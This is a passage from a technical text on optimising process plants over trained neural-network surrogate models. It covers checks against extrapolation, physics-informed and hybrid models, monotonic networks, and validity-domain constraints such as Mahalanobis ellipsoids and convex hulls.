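Yang and colleagues could recognise the error in their engine problem from the sign of one output. They trained a network on 64 simulated drives, each with 1,500 one-second observations. In an early version, which had no constraint keeping the inputs near the training data, the network predicted negative emissions for the best engine design. Later tests limited each input to its range in the data, but they gave the same impossible result, with combinations of fuel injection and engine speed that did not occur in the training data. When they confined the inputs to the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point, the solutions resembled recorded driving.

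Requiring predicted emissions to be at least zero is correct, but it only hides the problem, because the solver could stop at exactly zero emissions in the same region without data. Likewise, capping the turbine's predicted efficiency at 43.05% could produce a believable efficiency at an impossible fuel flow.

Some bad recommendations contain no value that looks wrong on its own. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict critics' scores for wines from chemical measurements, then searched for the measurements with the highest predicted score. The result combined high acidity with high pH. Each value was within its own range, but the combination makes no chemical sense because more acid lowers the pH, and the two are negatively correlated in the data. The high predicted score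 didn't signal a problem either, because the search was meant to find high scores.

Shi and colleagues argue that an impossible recommendation does not necessarily mean the network is a poor one, because people usually select a model for its overall accuracy, which does not test whether a recommendation respects the relationship between two particular inputs. They add that even if someone could make this wine, its predicted score would be untrustworthy, because the data contain nothing similar from which to estimate the error.

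An engineer can spot cases like this by plotting the recommendation against the plant's records, two variables at a time. When Ashraf and colleagues did so for fuel flow and compressor pressure, the box-bounds solution fell outside the ellipse around the plant's data. The turbine problem's six free inputs form only 15 pairs, so an engineer can look at all of them.

However, a point can look ordinary in every such plot and still be impossible. Suppose two streams $a$ and $b$ flow into a tank and vary independently by similar amounts, and the outflow is $c=a+b$. Each value is a deviation from the mean, in units of the standard deviation of $a$. The point $a=1$, $b=1$, $c=0$ looks ordinary in all three plots, but with those inflows the outflow should be 2.

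### Checks in order of effort

The quickest check is to list the variables that are at a bound. A variable may belong there if the bound is a real equipment limit, such as a fully open valve. It is more suspicious if the bound is only the lowest or highest value in the records, as with the turbine's 28.56 lb/s. The engineer can test such a bound by loosening it slightly on the computer and solving again. If the variable moves to the new bound, the recommendation depends on where the data end.

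Solving for several set points makes the pattern easier to see. Ashraf and colleagues raised the required power from 185 to 395 MW in steps of 15 MW, at three ambient temperatures. Without the validity domain, the solver returned a fuel flow of 28.56 lb/s for almost every set point, so the predicted power more than doubled on the same fuel. The other curves looked reasonable, because compressor pressure and predicted efficiency rose smoothly with power and heat rate fell, as they did with the validity domain. An engineer who plotted only the performance curves could have missed the problem.

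The next check is to compare the predicted outputs with the plant's history. Optimisation is meant to improve on past operation, so a value slightly better than any on record is not alarming, but a much larger improvement is more suspect. For a combined-cycle plant at 950 and 1,090 MW, *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* predicts an average efficiency gain of 0.76 percentage points over the plant's own operation at the same power. The turbine's box-bounds solution has a predicted efficiency 4.75 points above the machine's highest recorded value.

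The comparison should use records at similar power and in similar weather. In the runs at 22 °C with the validity domain, efficiency rose from 34.35% at 185 MW to 42.99% at 395 MW. A predicted efficiency of 42% is therefore ordinary near full power but would be very suspicious at 200 MW, even though it lies well inside the overall range.

The next checks compare quantities linked by an identity: efficiency with heat rate, energy in with energy out, and mass in with mass out. They need a few lines of arithmetic and some knowledge of the process. Balances are best applied to each piece of equipment as well as to the whole plant, because errors can cancel in a total. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, measured this effect in neural networks that predict the voltages throughout a power grid. On their largest grid, the power calculated from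 one network's voltages matched demand to 99.2% in total but only to 89.5% on average at the individual connection points.

If the recommendation passes, the engineer can retrain the model several times, with different random starting weights and different samples of the records, and compare the predictions at the recommended point. If the predictions vary much more there than at ordinary test records, the data do not determine the prediction at that point. It helps to train at least one checking model on records that the original model never used. The checking model's errors played no part in choosing the point, so its prediction is largely free of the selection effect.

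Agreement between retrained models is weaker evidence, because they can share an extrapolation error. In the made-up heat-rate example, ReLU networks that fit the records between 0 and 2 would all continue roughly the same straight line and predict about 7,900 kJ/kWh at $x=5$, where the true value is 8,800. Ansar and colleagues also note that the spread measures disagreement among networks and has no threshold calibrated against observed errors.

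A different check uses a second network, trained to predict the first network's errors. Once the optimiser has finished, the second network estimates the error at the recommended point. If the estimate exceeds a threshold chosen using validation data, the point counts as weakly modelled. In simulations of a refinery's crude distillation unit, which separates crude oil into products, the method found 10 of the 11 test points with large errors in the predicted flow of fuel oil and raised two false alarms.

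The error network then flagged all eight solutions in a study of different carbon dioxide limits, although all of them satisfied a validity-domain constraint. Their predicted errors ranged from 13 to 102 grams per second, against a threshold of 12. A recommendation can therefore be close to the data and still fall where the model fits badly. But the error network can be wrong too. When Ansar and colleagues used its output to correct the carbon dioxide predictions, the test RMSE rose from 0.78 to 2.55 kg/h.

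If a detailed simulator exists, the last check before any trial on the plant is to run it at the recommended point and see whether the learned model matches it there. Yang and colleagues note that finding the true optimum would require repeatedly optimising the learned model, evaluating the original function at the result, and adding that point to the training data.

However, a simulator also has errors. The refinery simulator matched the plant's flow rates to within a few percent, whereas the largest predicted error among the eight flagged solutions is about 0.2% of the fuel-oil flow. Running the simulator would show whether the flags were right, but it could not guarantee that the refinery would produce the simulated flows.

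### Perturbing the inputs is a weak check

Another common check is to add small random changes to the recommended inputs and see how much the predictions vary. Ashraf and colleagues did this for solutions at 385, 390 and 395 MW, using networks trained only on records up to 380 MW. The noise added to each input had a standard deviation of 1.2% of that input's standard deviation, and they ran 50 rounds of 1,000 samples.

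| Predicted output | 95% interval with validity domain | 95% interval without |
|---|---|---|
| Power (MW) | 2.2 | 2.6–2.8 |
| Efficiency (percentage points) | 0.16–0.17 | 0.22–0.23 |
| Heat rate (kJ/kWh) | 36–40 | 41–42 |

The intervals are slightly wider without the validity domain, which Ashraf and colleagues attribute to the distance from the training data. They are still narrow, even though the predicted efficiencies and heat rates were far outside the turbine's operating range. An engineer who saw only a 2.6 MW interval on a 390 MW prediction would probably call the solution robust.

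The reason is that the test never compares the model with the plant. For small noise $\eta$ with covariance matrix $S$, the standard deviation of the prediction is approximately

$$\sqrt{\nabla\hat f(\hat x)^{\top}\,S\,\nabla\hat f(\hat x)},$$

where $\nabla\hat f(\hat x)$ is the slope of the learned model at the recommended point. The true function $f$ does not appear. A model that is wrong by 1,000 kJ/kWh everywhere gives the same interval as a perfect one. At a minimum in the interior of the search region the slope is zero, so the interval almost vanishes there whether or not the prediction is right.

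The interval can even be narrower where the model is less accurate. In the made-up example, the heat rate falls by 400 kJ/kWh per unit of $x$ at $x=1$, where the network is exact. Noise in $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore gives a 95% interval of about ±8 kJ/kWh. At the false optimum, $x=5$, the predicted slope is only 200 kJ/kWh per unit of $x$, so the interval narrows to about ±4 kJ/kWh, although the prediction is wrong by 900 kJ/kWh.

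The noise was also tiny compared with the errors in question. For fuel flow, it was 1.2% of a standard deviation, or about 0.07 lb/s, while the two solutions in the main comparison at 390 MW differ by 18.8 lb/s, nearly 280 times as much. Perturbing the inputs is still useful for estimating how much it matters that controllers never hold a set point exactly, provided that the model is accurate near the recommendation.

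### Searching for the worst violation

The checks so far start from a recommendation, but an engineer can also use a solver to search for a trained network's worst failure before anyone relies on the network. This method is well developed for power grids, where operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading any line. A trained network can predict these outputs much faster than a solver can compute them, but its predictions may break a limit.

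Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, searched for the demand that would lead to the largest violation. They let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum and called the set of all such demands $D$. They wrote the trained ReLU network as linear constraints with binary variables, as one does to optimise over it, and added the grid's equations for the flow on each line. The solver then finds

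$$\max_{d\in D}\;\max_{l}\;\Big(\big|F_l(\hat p(d),d)\big|-F_l^{\max}\Big),$$

where $\hat p(d)$ is the set of generator outputs that the network predicts for demand $d$, $F_l$ is the equation that gives the flow on line $l$, and $F_l^{\max}$ is the line's limit. A positive result is the size of the worst overload. If the solver completes its branch-and-bound search, the result is also a proof that no demand in $D$ causes a larger one.

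For comparison, they also recorded the worst overload among the 100,000 sampled demands they had used for training and testing. The table shows results for four of the seven grids, each averaged over five trained networks. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

| Grid | Worst overload in the samples (MW) | Worst overload in all of $D$ (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 57 buses | 0.0 | 0.0 |
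| 118 buses | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across all seven grids, counting both generator and line limits, the true worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst one found by sampling. Yet the networks' mean prediction error on the test set was below 1% of the generators' ranges. The search took a few minutes on a laptop. For the 57-bus grid, it also proved that the network overloads no line anywhere in $D$, which no amount of sampling could prove.

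The worst demands lay at the edge of $D$. On three of the grids, Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points from both ends of every load's range and searched again with the same networks. Every worst-case figure fell below 20% of its original value. They conclude that a network should be trained on a wider range than it will operate in. This is easy with a simulator but harder on a plant, where the wider range may be unsafe or unprofitable.

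A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the equations it uses. Venzke and colleagues used a linear approximation that treats the size of every voltage as constant. Giraud and colleagues used the full nonlinear equations on grids of up to 793 buses. A complete search takes too long there, so they stopped after at most five minutes and reported an upper limit on the violation.

Such upper bounds can be very loose. For one network on the 793-bus grid, the largest violation of a generator's power limit in 5,000 test cases was 0.75 per unit (multiples of a fixed base power), but the upper bound from the search was 3,820. The true worst case could be anywhere between the two. When Giraud and colleagues penalised a quickly computed version of this bound during training, the guaranteed upper bound fell to 4.66, while the worst test case barely changed, at 0.76.

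Can an engineer do the same for the turbine? The grid search works because the flow equations are known, so the solver can calculate the real consequence of any prediction. The corresponding search for the turbine would maximise $|\hat f(x)-f(x)|$, and nobody has an equation for $f$. But the engineer can search for the worst contradiction between predictions. With $\hat e$ for predicted efficiency as a fraction and $\hat q$ for predicted heat rate, the problem is

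$$\max_{x\in D}\;\left|\hat e(x)-\frac{3600}{\hat q(x)}\right|,$$

where $D$ is now the set of inputs that the optimiser may search. If the maximum is 5 percentage points, at least one of the networks is wrong by 2.5 points or more somewhere in $D$. A small maximum is less informative. The two networks learn the same quantity in two forms from the same records, so they may well make matching errors. The fuel balance is a stronger reference because it also involves the power network and the measured fuel flow. Predictions that agree with each other can still imply more electricity than the fuel could supply.

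## Writing known process physics into the problem

An engineer who can detect an impossible recommendation with an identity can also prevent it by building that identity into the optimisation problem. Known physics is the first remedy to apply because conservation laws hold outside the range of the data as well as within it.

### Computing a quantity instead of learning it

Suppose a column splits a feed of 100 tonnes per hour (t/h) into a light product that sells for $600 a tonne and a heavy one that sells for $400. It now makes 50 t/h of each. An engineer trains a separate network to predict each product's flow, and the optimiser proposes a new temperature. At that temperature, the column would make 48 t/h of light product and 52 t/h of heavy, but each network predicts 1 t/h too much.

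| | Light (t/h) | Heavy (t/h) | Sum (t/h) | Sales ($/h) | Change ($/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present temperature | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50,000 | – |
| New temperature, true flows | 48 | 52 | 100 | 49,600 | −400 |
| Two learned flows | 49 | 53 | 102 | 50,600 | +600 |
| Light learned, heavy by difference | 49 | 51 | 100 | 49,800 | −200 |
| Heavy learned, light by difference | 47 | 53 | 100 | 49,400 | −600 |

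Together, the two networks overpredict production by 2 t/h, which adds $1,000 an hour to the predicted sales and makes a loss look like a gain. Each network is wrong by only about 2%, which would look good in a test, but the optimiser favours temperatures where the sum of their predictions is too high because every extra predicted tonne adds to the predicted sales.

If the network learns only one flow and the engineer subtracts it from the feed to get the other, the false gain disappears. An error of $e$ t/h in the learned flow now raises one product and lowers the other, so predicted sales are wrong by $200e$. A large error can still produce a false gain, such as $200 an hour if the network overestimated the light product by 3 t/h.

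The same step applies to the separate efficiency and heat-rate networks of Ashraf and colleagues, whose predictions were inconsistent at the box-bounds solution. One network for heat rate is enough, since efficiency can be calculated from it. Power, fuel flow and efficiency are also linked, but the choice of which one to calculate affects the result. Calculating efficiency from the predicted power and the fuel flow would have made the false solution look even better, at about 70%. Calculating power from the fuel flow and predicted efficiency would have given about 265 MW, so the solver would have had to raise the fuel flow to about 42 lb/s to reach 390 MW, even at the same optimistic efficiency.

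### Balances as constraints

An engineer can also leave the learned model unchanged and give the solver the balance as a known constraint $h_k$. This works well when the balance links variables that the solver can adjust, such as the flows between two units, but badly when every term is a network's prediction. In the column example, requiring the two predicted flows to sum to exactly 100 t/h would permit only the temperatures at which the networks' errors cancel. With one temperature to adjust, that might leave a few isolated points or none. A tolerance of 0.5 t/h would permit more temperatures but also let the optimiser gain up to 0.5 t/h of product that doesn't exist.

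How many balances the solver can enforce depends on how much of the plant the learned model replaces. Misener and Biegler compare three levels.

| The learned model replaces | Where conservation laws still hold | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plant | Nowhere, if the model extrapolates | Simple, derivative-free |
| One unit, such as a reactor | Across the plant, but not necessarily inside the unit | Medium-scale |
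| A calculation inside a unit, such as a physical property | Across the plant and inside the unit | Large-scale |

*Process flowsheet optimization with surrogate and implicit formulations of a Gibbs reactor* (2023) works at the middle level. It replaces the equations of one reactor with a learned model and keeps the equations of every other unit. At this level the engineer may still need to constrain the learned unit's outputs. In *Superstructure Optimization with Embedded Neural Networks for Sustainable Aviation Fuel Production* (2025), networks predict the composition of some streams, and added constraints make the mass fractions in each stream sum to one.

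### Soft and hard physics in training

Physics can also enter during training. The common method adds a penalty for breaking a known equation, and the result is a physics-informed neural network. For a linear balance $Ax+By=b$ between inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|\hat y_i-y_i\|^2+\lambda\,\|Ax_i+B\hat y_i-b\|^2\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the balance against the fit. This is a soft constraint. It makes the imbalance small on average at the training points, but an optimiser is free to choose other points, where the imbalance may be large.

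A hard constraint holds at every input. One way to obtain it is to predict some outputs and solve the equations for the rest, as in the column example. Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026), in *PL-KKT-hPINN*, note that this can require solving nonlinear equations, which costs time and can cause numerical trouble. The other way is projection, which moves the network's output $\hat y$ to the nearest point that satisfies the balance. Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, add it to the network as a fixed final step, equivalent to

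$$\tilde y=\hat y-B^{\top}(BB^{\top})^{-1}(Ax+B\hat y-b).$$

The last bracket is the imbalance. For the column, the formula subtracts half the imbalance from each predicted flow, so 49 and 53 t/h become 48 and 52 t/h. These match the true flows only because both networks overpredicted by the same amount, 1 t/h. Predictions of 50 and 52 t/h would become 49 and 51 t/h, which balance but are still wrong.

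Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a reactor, a chemical plant and a distillation system. For the reactor, the imbalance in scaled units was about $10^{-1}$ with a plain network, $10^{-4}$ with a penalty and $10^{-7}$ with projection. For the chemical plant, the imbalance was near $10^{-3}$ with or without the penalty.

| Test RMSE (scaled, × 10⁻³) | Chemical plant | Distillation |
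|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.04 | 4.29 |
| Penalty in training | 4.20 | 15.55 |
| Projection after training only | 1.02 | 4.28 |
| Projection during training | 0.77 | 3.50 |

The penalty made the predictions much worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing $\lambda$. Projection improved the predictions only when it was used during training. Chen and colleagues measured prediction error but did not optimise over the networks, so their results do not show whether the recommendations improved.

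Energy balances are harder to enforce because they multiply flows by enthalpies that depend on temperature, and there is no general formula for projecting a network's output onto a nonlinear equation. *Picard-KKT-hPINN* (2025) enforced atomic and enthalpy balances in a model of a methanol reactor and beat a plain network when data were scarce. *ENFORCE* (2025) tested projection onto nonlinear equations on distillation and on a blending problem with product specifications. Many of these methods repeat a projection step until the remaining imbalance is small enough. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the repetition by dividing the input range into regions and using a linear approximation in each. The network satisfies the approximation exactly, so it satisfies the original equation only approximately.

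### What soft physics does to the recommendation

In *Physics Informed Piecewise Linear Neural Networks for Process Optimization*, Koksal and Aydin (2023) optimised over networks trained with and without a mass-balance penalty. They studied a simulated blending tank, real data from a refinery column and a simulated crude oil unit.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blending: networks that led to the true optimum | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
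| Blending: mean solve time | 5.6 s | 1.4 s |
| Refinery column: networks that led to the estimated optimum | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Refinery column: mean solve time | 20.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Crude unit: feasible recommendations | 31 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

In the blending problem, two streams carry a component A, and the optimiser has to minimise its share in the outlet. The lowest possible share is 0.233. According to the mixing equations, the two worst recommendations without the penalty would give 0.276 and 0.257. The two groups of networks had almost equal average test errors (0.0070 without the penalty and 0.0065 with it), so an engineer could not have predicted this difference from the test errors.

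All five penalised networks recommended the right settings, but their predictions at the optimum still violated the balance equation used in the penalty. The predicted outlets contained between 5% less and 16% more of A than those settings would put in. Without the penalty, the excess ranged from 4% to 34%. Similarly, *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025) optimises biodiesel production over a physics-informed network that occasionally violates a constraint the real process always satisfies, so it adds that constraint to the problem.

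The refinery result is weaker evidence than it looks. The task was to minimise the heavy residue at the highest crude oil flow by choosing the six other product flows. Koksal and Aydin had no detailed model of the column, so they took the optimum from the mass balance. Residue is crude oil minus the other products, so it is lowest when all six are at their maximum. An engineer could find that point by subtraction, without any network. But the mass balance does not show whether the column can produce the maximum of all six products at once.

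The benefit also depended on how the solver represented the network. The blending and refinery results in the table use the exact tanh activation function. For the crude unit, where exact tanh would have been hard to solve, Koksal and Aydin used ReLU networks or approximated tanh with three or five straight segments. They also tried the segments on the refinery column, which sped up the search. With three segments, one of the five penalised networks led to the estimated optimum, compared with two of the five plain ones. With five segments, all five penalised networks did, compared with two plain ones.

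### Known signs and monotonic effects

Often an engineer knows the direction of an effect but not its size. With everything else held constant, for example, more fuel gives more power. A monotonic network builds this in. The min-max network, which *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) traces to Sill in 1997, has the form

$$g(x)=\min_k\,\max_j\,\big(w_{kj}^{\top}x+b_{kj}\big),\qquad w_{kj}\ge 0.$$

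Each expression in brackets is a plane that never falls as an input rises. Taking the largest or smallest of several such planes preserves this property, so the network is monotonic whatever weights training produces. The engineer reverses the sign of any input that should lower the output, and leaves the weights free for any input whose direction of effect is unknown.

An alternative is to make all the weights of an ordinary network positive, for example by squaring them. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), a medical study, cites proofs that positively weighted networks can approximate any monotonic function. With ReLU activations, however, the output of a network whose weights are all positive can only curve upwards, so it cannot represent an effect that levels off, such as a reactor yield that rises more and more slowly with temperature.

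Monotonicity can also be imposed as a soft constraint. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes both a monotonic architecture and a penalty on slopes with the wrong sign. As with balances, only the architecture guarantees monotonicity at the point an optimiser chooses.

Requiring predicted power to rise with both fuel flow and compressor pressure would probably not have corrected the turbine recommendation. The solver could still trade one for the other, because the sign of the gain (the change in output per unit change in input) does not determine how much power each pound of fuel adds. To prevent this, the engineer would need a lower limit on the gain. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (Hartman, 2000) addresses such limits.

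### Learning only the unknown part

A hybrid model keeps the equations that engineers know and uses a network for what is missing, usually the reaction rates. In a chemical reactor, for instance, the mass balance of each substance is

$$\text{accumulation}=\text{flow in}-\text{flow out}+\text{net production by reaction},$$

and the network supplies only the rates in the last term. If a reaction uses one molecule each of two substances, the model subtracts equal amounts of both. Whatever rate the network predicts, no atoms appear or disappear.

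Hybrid models tend to extrapolate better. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports a study of antibody production that trained models on runs with low product concentrations and tested them on runs with high ones. The hybrid model's error rose by 5–10%, compared with 50–80% for partial least squares, a linear statistical method. The comparison somewhat favours the hybrid because a linear method is a weak baseline. But in *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026), a hybrid model also predicted an unseen polymerisation run much better than a network that had learned the full dynamics.

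Better predictions do not always lead to good recommendations. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen, while a side reaction burns some of the ethylene. They trained hybrid models, which used neural networks for the two reaction rates, and black-box models, which used a neural network for the whole behaviour of the reactor. An optimiser chose three feed rates, a recycle fraction and the temperature to maximise profit. The profit losses below come from testing the recommended settings in the simulated plant.

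| Model | Validation error (% of mean concentration) | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form of rate equation, 1% measurement noise | – | 1.3% |
| Hybrid, trained on the rates themselves | 0.7% | Negligible |
| Hybrid, trained on concentrations with 1% noise | 2.2% | Just over 30% at worst |
| Black box, trained on concentrations with 1% noise | 4.8% | Over 50% at worst |

The worst cases come from 20 networks of each kind and three starting points for the optimiser. Profit is 7.4% of revenue at the plant's optimum, so losing 30% of profit means losing about 2% of revenue. That is still serious at such a thin margin, and Dake and colleagues remark that it may be better not to optimise at all when losses are this large. The hybrid and the black box both took roughly 12 hours to train. Dake and colleagues do not report how long the optimiser took with each model.

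The losses arose because the hybrid models' rates were wrong, although the concentrations matched. Extrapolation was not the cause, since the training data covered exactly the range that the optimiser could search, and the models also conserved mass at every point. A plant normally measures concentrations, which depend on the rates, flows and recycle streams together. Different rate functions can therefore fit the concentrations almost equally well but put the highest profit at different settings. In one test, Dake and colleagues started training from networks that already led to the plant's true optimum and used noise-free concentrations. Training moved the weights away, and the resulting models only occasionally recovered the optimum.

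About 0.25% of the data was enough to fit the nine constants in the rate equation with the correct form. The form of the equation therefore helped far more than the balances did. If an engineer has good reason to trust a particular rate equation, fitting its constants is better than training a network to replace it. If not, a monotonic rate network might help, but Dake and colleagues leave testing that to future work.

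### When the physics is incomplete or wrong

Balance equations rule out few errors when a model has many outputs. The distillation model of Chen and colleagues has ten outputs and two balance equations, so eight outputs can still take any value. Four of the ten outputs are the heating and cooling duties of the columns, which appear in neither equation. An optimiser that minimises energy use could exploit errors in these duties while both balances hold exactly.

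Measured data also cause difficulty because flow meters have errors, so the recorded flows rarely balance. Chen and colleagues could discard any simulated record whose imbalance exceeded a tolerance between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$, but no plant records are that accurate. In the blending study, the penalty raised the average training error from 0.0037 to 0.0043 because the noisy data did not satisfy the balance. Engineers usually reconcile such data before training by adjusting each measurement slightly, and the least reliable ones most, until the balances close.

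Computing a flow by difference also moves every other meter's error into that flow. If a feed of 100 t/h splits into 97 and 3 t/h, and the feed meter reads 1% high, subtraction gives 4 t/h for the smaller flow, which is a third too high. Learning the small flow and computing the large one is therefore safer.

A wrong equation is worse than a missing one, because more data cannot correct it. Suppose the column also vents 2 t/h of gas that the engineer has left out of the balance. The predicted product flows will then total 2 t/h too much at every setting. If the solver also checks measured flows against the balance with a tolerance of 1 t/h, it will reject settings at which the plant already runs well. Dake and colleagues cite a related result from 1994 that if a model's structure is wrong, there may be no choice of constants that puts its optimum at the same settings as the plant's.

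An assumed sign can be wrong in the same way. In the made-up heat-rate example, every record between 0 and 2 shows the heat rate falling as the setting rises. An engineer who made this a rule would get a network whose predicted heat rate cannot start rising at 3, and the optimiser would always choose the highest permitted setting. Before imposing any equation or sign, the engineer should check it against records of good operation. If those records violate a balance by more than the meters' errors can explain, either the balance is missing something or a meter is faulty. This check could not have caught the wrong sign, because every record agreed with it, so a sign rule needs a physical reason that also holds beyond the data.

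## Restricting the optimiser to the region of the data

Equations remove only the errors that an engineer can anticipate. Many relationships in a plant have no reliable equation, and for those, past operation is the best guide to what the machine can do. Engineers can use the operating records to build a validity domain, the region of operating conditions that the data covers, and give it to the solver as another constraint.

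The idea goes back to early work on neural networks. In 1992 Leonard, Kramer and Ungar described a network that computes its own reliability, and in 1994 Courrieu published three algorithms for estimating where a feedforward network is valid. In the earliest example in the review by Shi and colleagues, from 2006, Teixeira and colleagues used clustering to find the region where a model's predictions are reliable. Most later methods use an outlier detector as a constraint, so the solver can return only points that resemble the recorded data.

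### From a box to an ellipse

Box bounds, $x^L\le x\le x^U$, add almost no computation for the solver, but when variables are correlated they allow combinations that the plant rarely produces. For example, if two standardised variables (each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) have a correlation of 0.95 and the box runs from −2 to 2 for each, the points (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5) both satisfy the bounds. The first is ordinary, but the second pairs a low value of one variable with a high value of the other, which almost never happens in the plant.

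The Mahalanobis distance separates them. It measures how far a point lies from the mean $\mu$ of the records, using their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each variable and the way each pair varies together:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}\;\le\;\tau.$$

For two standardised variables with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$d^2=\frac{x_1^2-2\rho x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

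At (1.5, 1.5) the result is $0.225/0.0975=2.31$, so the distance is 1.5. At (−1.5, 1.5) it is $8.775/0.0975=90$, so the distance is 9.5. If the records follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within a distance of 2.45 from the mean. With 2.45 as the threshold, the first point passes and the second fails.

Both points are a straight-line distance of 2.12 from the centre. But the records have a standard deviation of 1.40 along the diagonal and only 0.22 across it, and the Mahalanobis distance divides the distance in each of these directions by its standard deviation. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance therefore restricts the optimiser to an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two variables. This limit adds one convex quadratic inequality to the problem, which standard solvers accept directly.

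The ellipsoid can also detect errors that no two-variable plot shows. In the earlier tank example, with inflows $a$ and $b$ and outflow $c=a+b$, the impossible point $a=1$, $b=1$, $c=0$ looked ordinary in all three plots. If meter noise gives $c-a-b$ a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared distance of this point is $1^2+1^2+(2/0.1)^2=402$, so the distance is about 20. But if one variable is an exact sum of others, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and the engineer has to drop that variable before computing the distance.

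An ellipsoid can extend past the records in the direction in which the variables usually move together. Ashraf and colleagues used this, along with much higher upper bounds, to find solutions at 385, 390 and 395 MW, though the training records stopped at 380 MW. The recommended fuel flows and compressor pressures were outside the training range but close to the plant's records at those powers, which had not been used to train the networks. This is encouraging, but the extrapolation went only 4% beyond the training limit. The researchers had also adjusted the tolerance until the solutions fell inside ellipses drawn around the data, so some of the agreement may come from that adjustment.

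### Limiting only the unusual directions

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which standardised records vary, ordered from most to least. If the columns of $\Phi$ are the first $k$ directions and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations, the constraint is

$$\big\|(I-\Phi\Phi^{\top})\,S^{-1}(x-\mu)\big\|^2\;\le\;\gamma.$$

The left side is the squared length of the residual, the part of the point that the first $k$ directions cannot reproduce. In the two-variable example with $k=1$, it is 0 at (1.5, 1.5) and 4.5 at (−1.5, 1.5). It is also 0 at (10, 10), because that point lies along the retained direction. The constraint does not limit movement along the retained directions, so the engineer has to keep the box bounds as well.

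A residual constraint can easily be too strict. Shi and colleagues, who adapted the constraint from a penalty in earlier work, keep all but one direction and set $\gamma$ to 0.00001. In the two-variable example, these settings would allow a deviation of only 0.003 across the diagonal, where the records have a standard deviation of 0.22. About 99% of normally distributed records would violate the constraint.

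A cruder way to respect correlation is to limit one pair of variables at a time. Ashraf, Dua and Debnath (2025), in *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants*, scale the variables of a 660 MW coal-fired plant from 0 to 1 and require

$$|x_i'-x_{i+1}'|<\tau$$

for variables with correlations above 0.9. Each inequality defines a band around the diagonal, and it amounts to two linear constraints, so it is cheap. But it assumes that both variables are at the same fraction of their range at the same time. One false reading that doubles the recorded range of steam pressure would halve the scaled values of all the genuine readings, and many real operating points would fall outside the band.

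### Convex hulls

The convex hull needs no mean, covariance or threshold. A point belongs to it if it is a weighted average of the records $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda_jx_j,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda_j=1,\qquad \lambda_j\ge 0.$$

These constraints are linear, but each record adds a variable $\lambda_j$. Maragno and colleagues shorten the computation with clustering and with column generation, which adds records to the problem only as needed. They also let the user enlarge the hull by a chosen amount, so that the search can go slightly beyond the observed range.

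A single bad record can greatly enlarge the hull. If one faulty reading at (−1.5, 1.5) enters a set of 577 records with a correlation of 0.95, the hull stretches to include it and everything between it and the rest of the data. The ellipse barely changes, and the faulty reading still has a Mahalanobis distance of 8.8 when the mean and covariance are calculated with it included.

With many variables, the hull has the opposite fault and rejects ordinary operation. Suppose the turbine's nine inputs were normally distributed and the engineer rescaled them to remove the correlations. A typical new record would lie about 3 standard deviations from the mean. Only 0.13% of records would lie beyond the plane through that record perpendicular to the line joining it to the mean. With 577 records, there is a 46% chance that none lies beyond this plane, which would put the new record outside the hull.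 The actual chance of rejection is higher, because any other plane through the new record with no data beyond it would also exclude it.

A single hull also fills gaps. If the plant runs at half load and at full load but never in between, the hull contains all the intermediate points. The remedy is to sort the records into clusters, give each cluster its own hull, and let the solver choose one. With a binary variable $z_c$ for each cluster $c$, the constraints become

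$$x=\sum_j\lambda_jx_j,\qquad \sum_{j\in c}\lambda_j=z_c,\qquad \sum_c z_c=1,\qquad \lambda_j\ge0.$$

Only the chosen cluster has weights above zero. The result depends on the clustering. If the engineer splits one continuous range into several clusters, the solver may miss good settings in the gaps between them.

### Adding the outputs to the hull

The hull can include the outputs as well as the inputs. If $y_j$ is the output of record $j$, the extended hull adds the condition

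$$\hat f(x)=\sum_j\lambda_jy_j,$$

with the same weights that produce $x$. The model's prediction must then be an average that the records could support. The turbine's false efficiency of 47.80% would fail immediately, because no weighted average of recorded efficiencies can exceed the highest of them, 42.97%. The extra condition is linear once the solver has the network's equations.

The same property can exclude a real improvement. In the made-up heat-rate example, the true curve is $8400+100(x-3)^2$. Suppose the plant has run only at $x=2$ and $x=4$, both with a heat rate of 8,500 kJ/kWh. Every weighted average of those outputs is 8,500, so a correct prediction of 8,400 at $x=3$ violates the constraint. The solver therefore cannot choose the best setting, although the ordinary hull would allow it.

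### Curves and clusters

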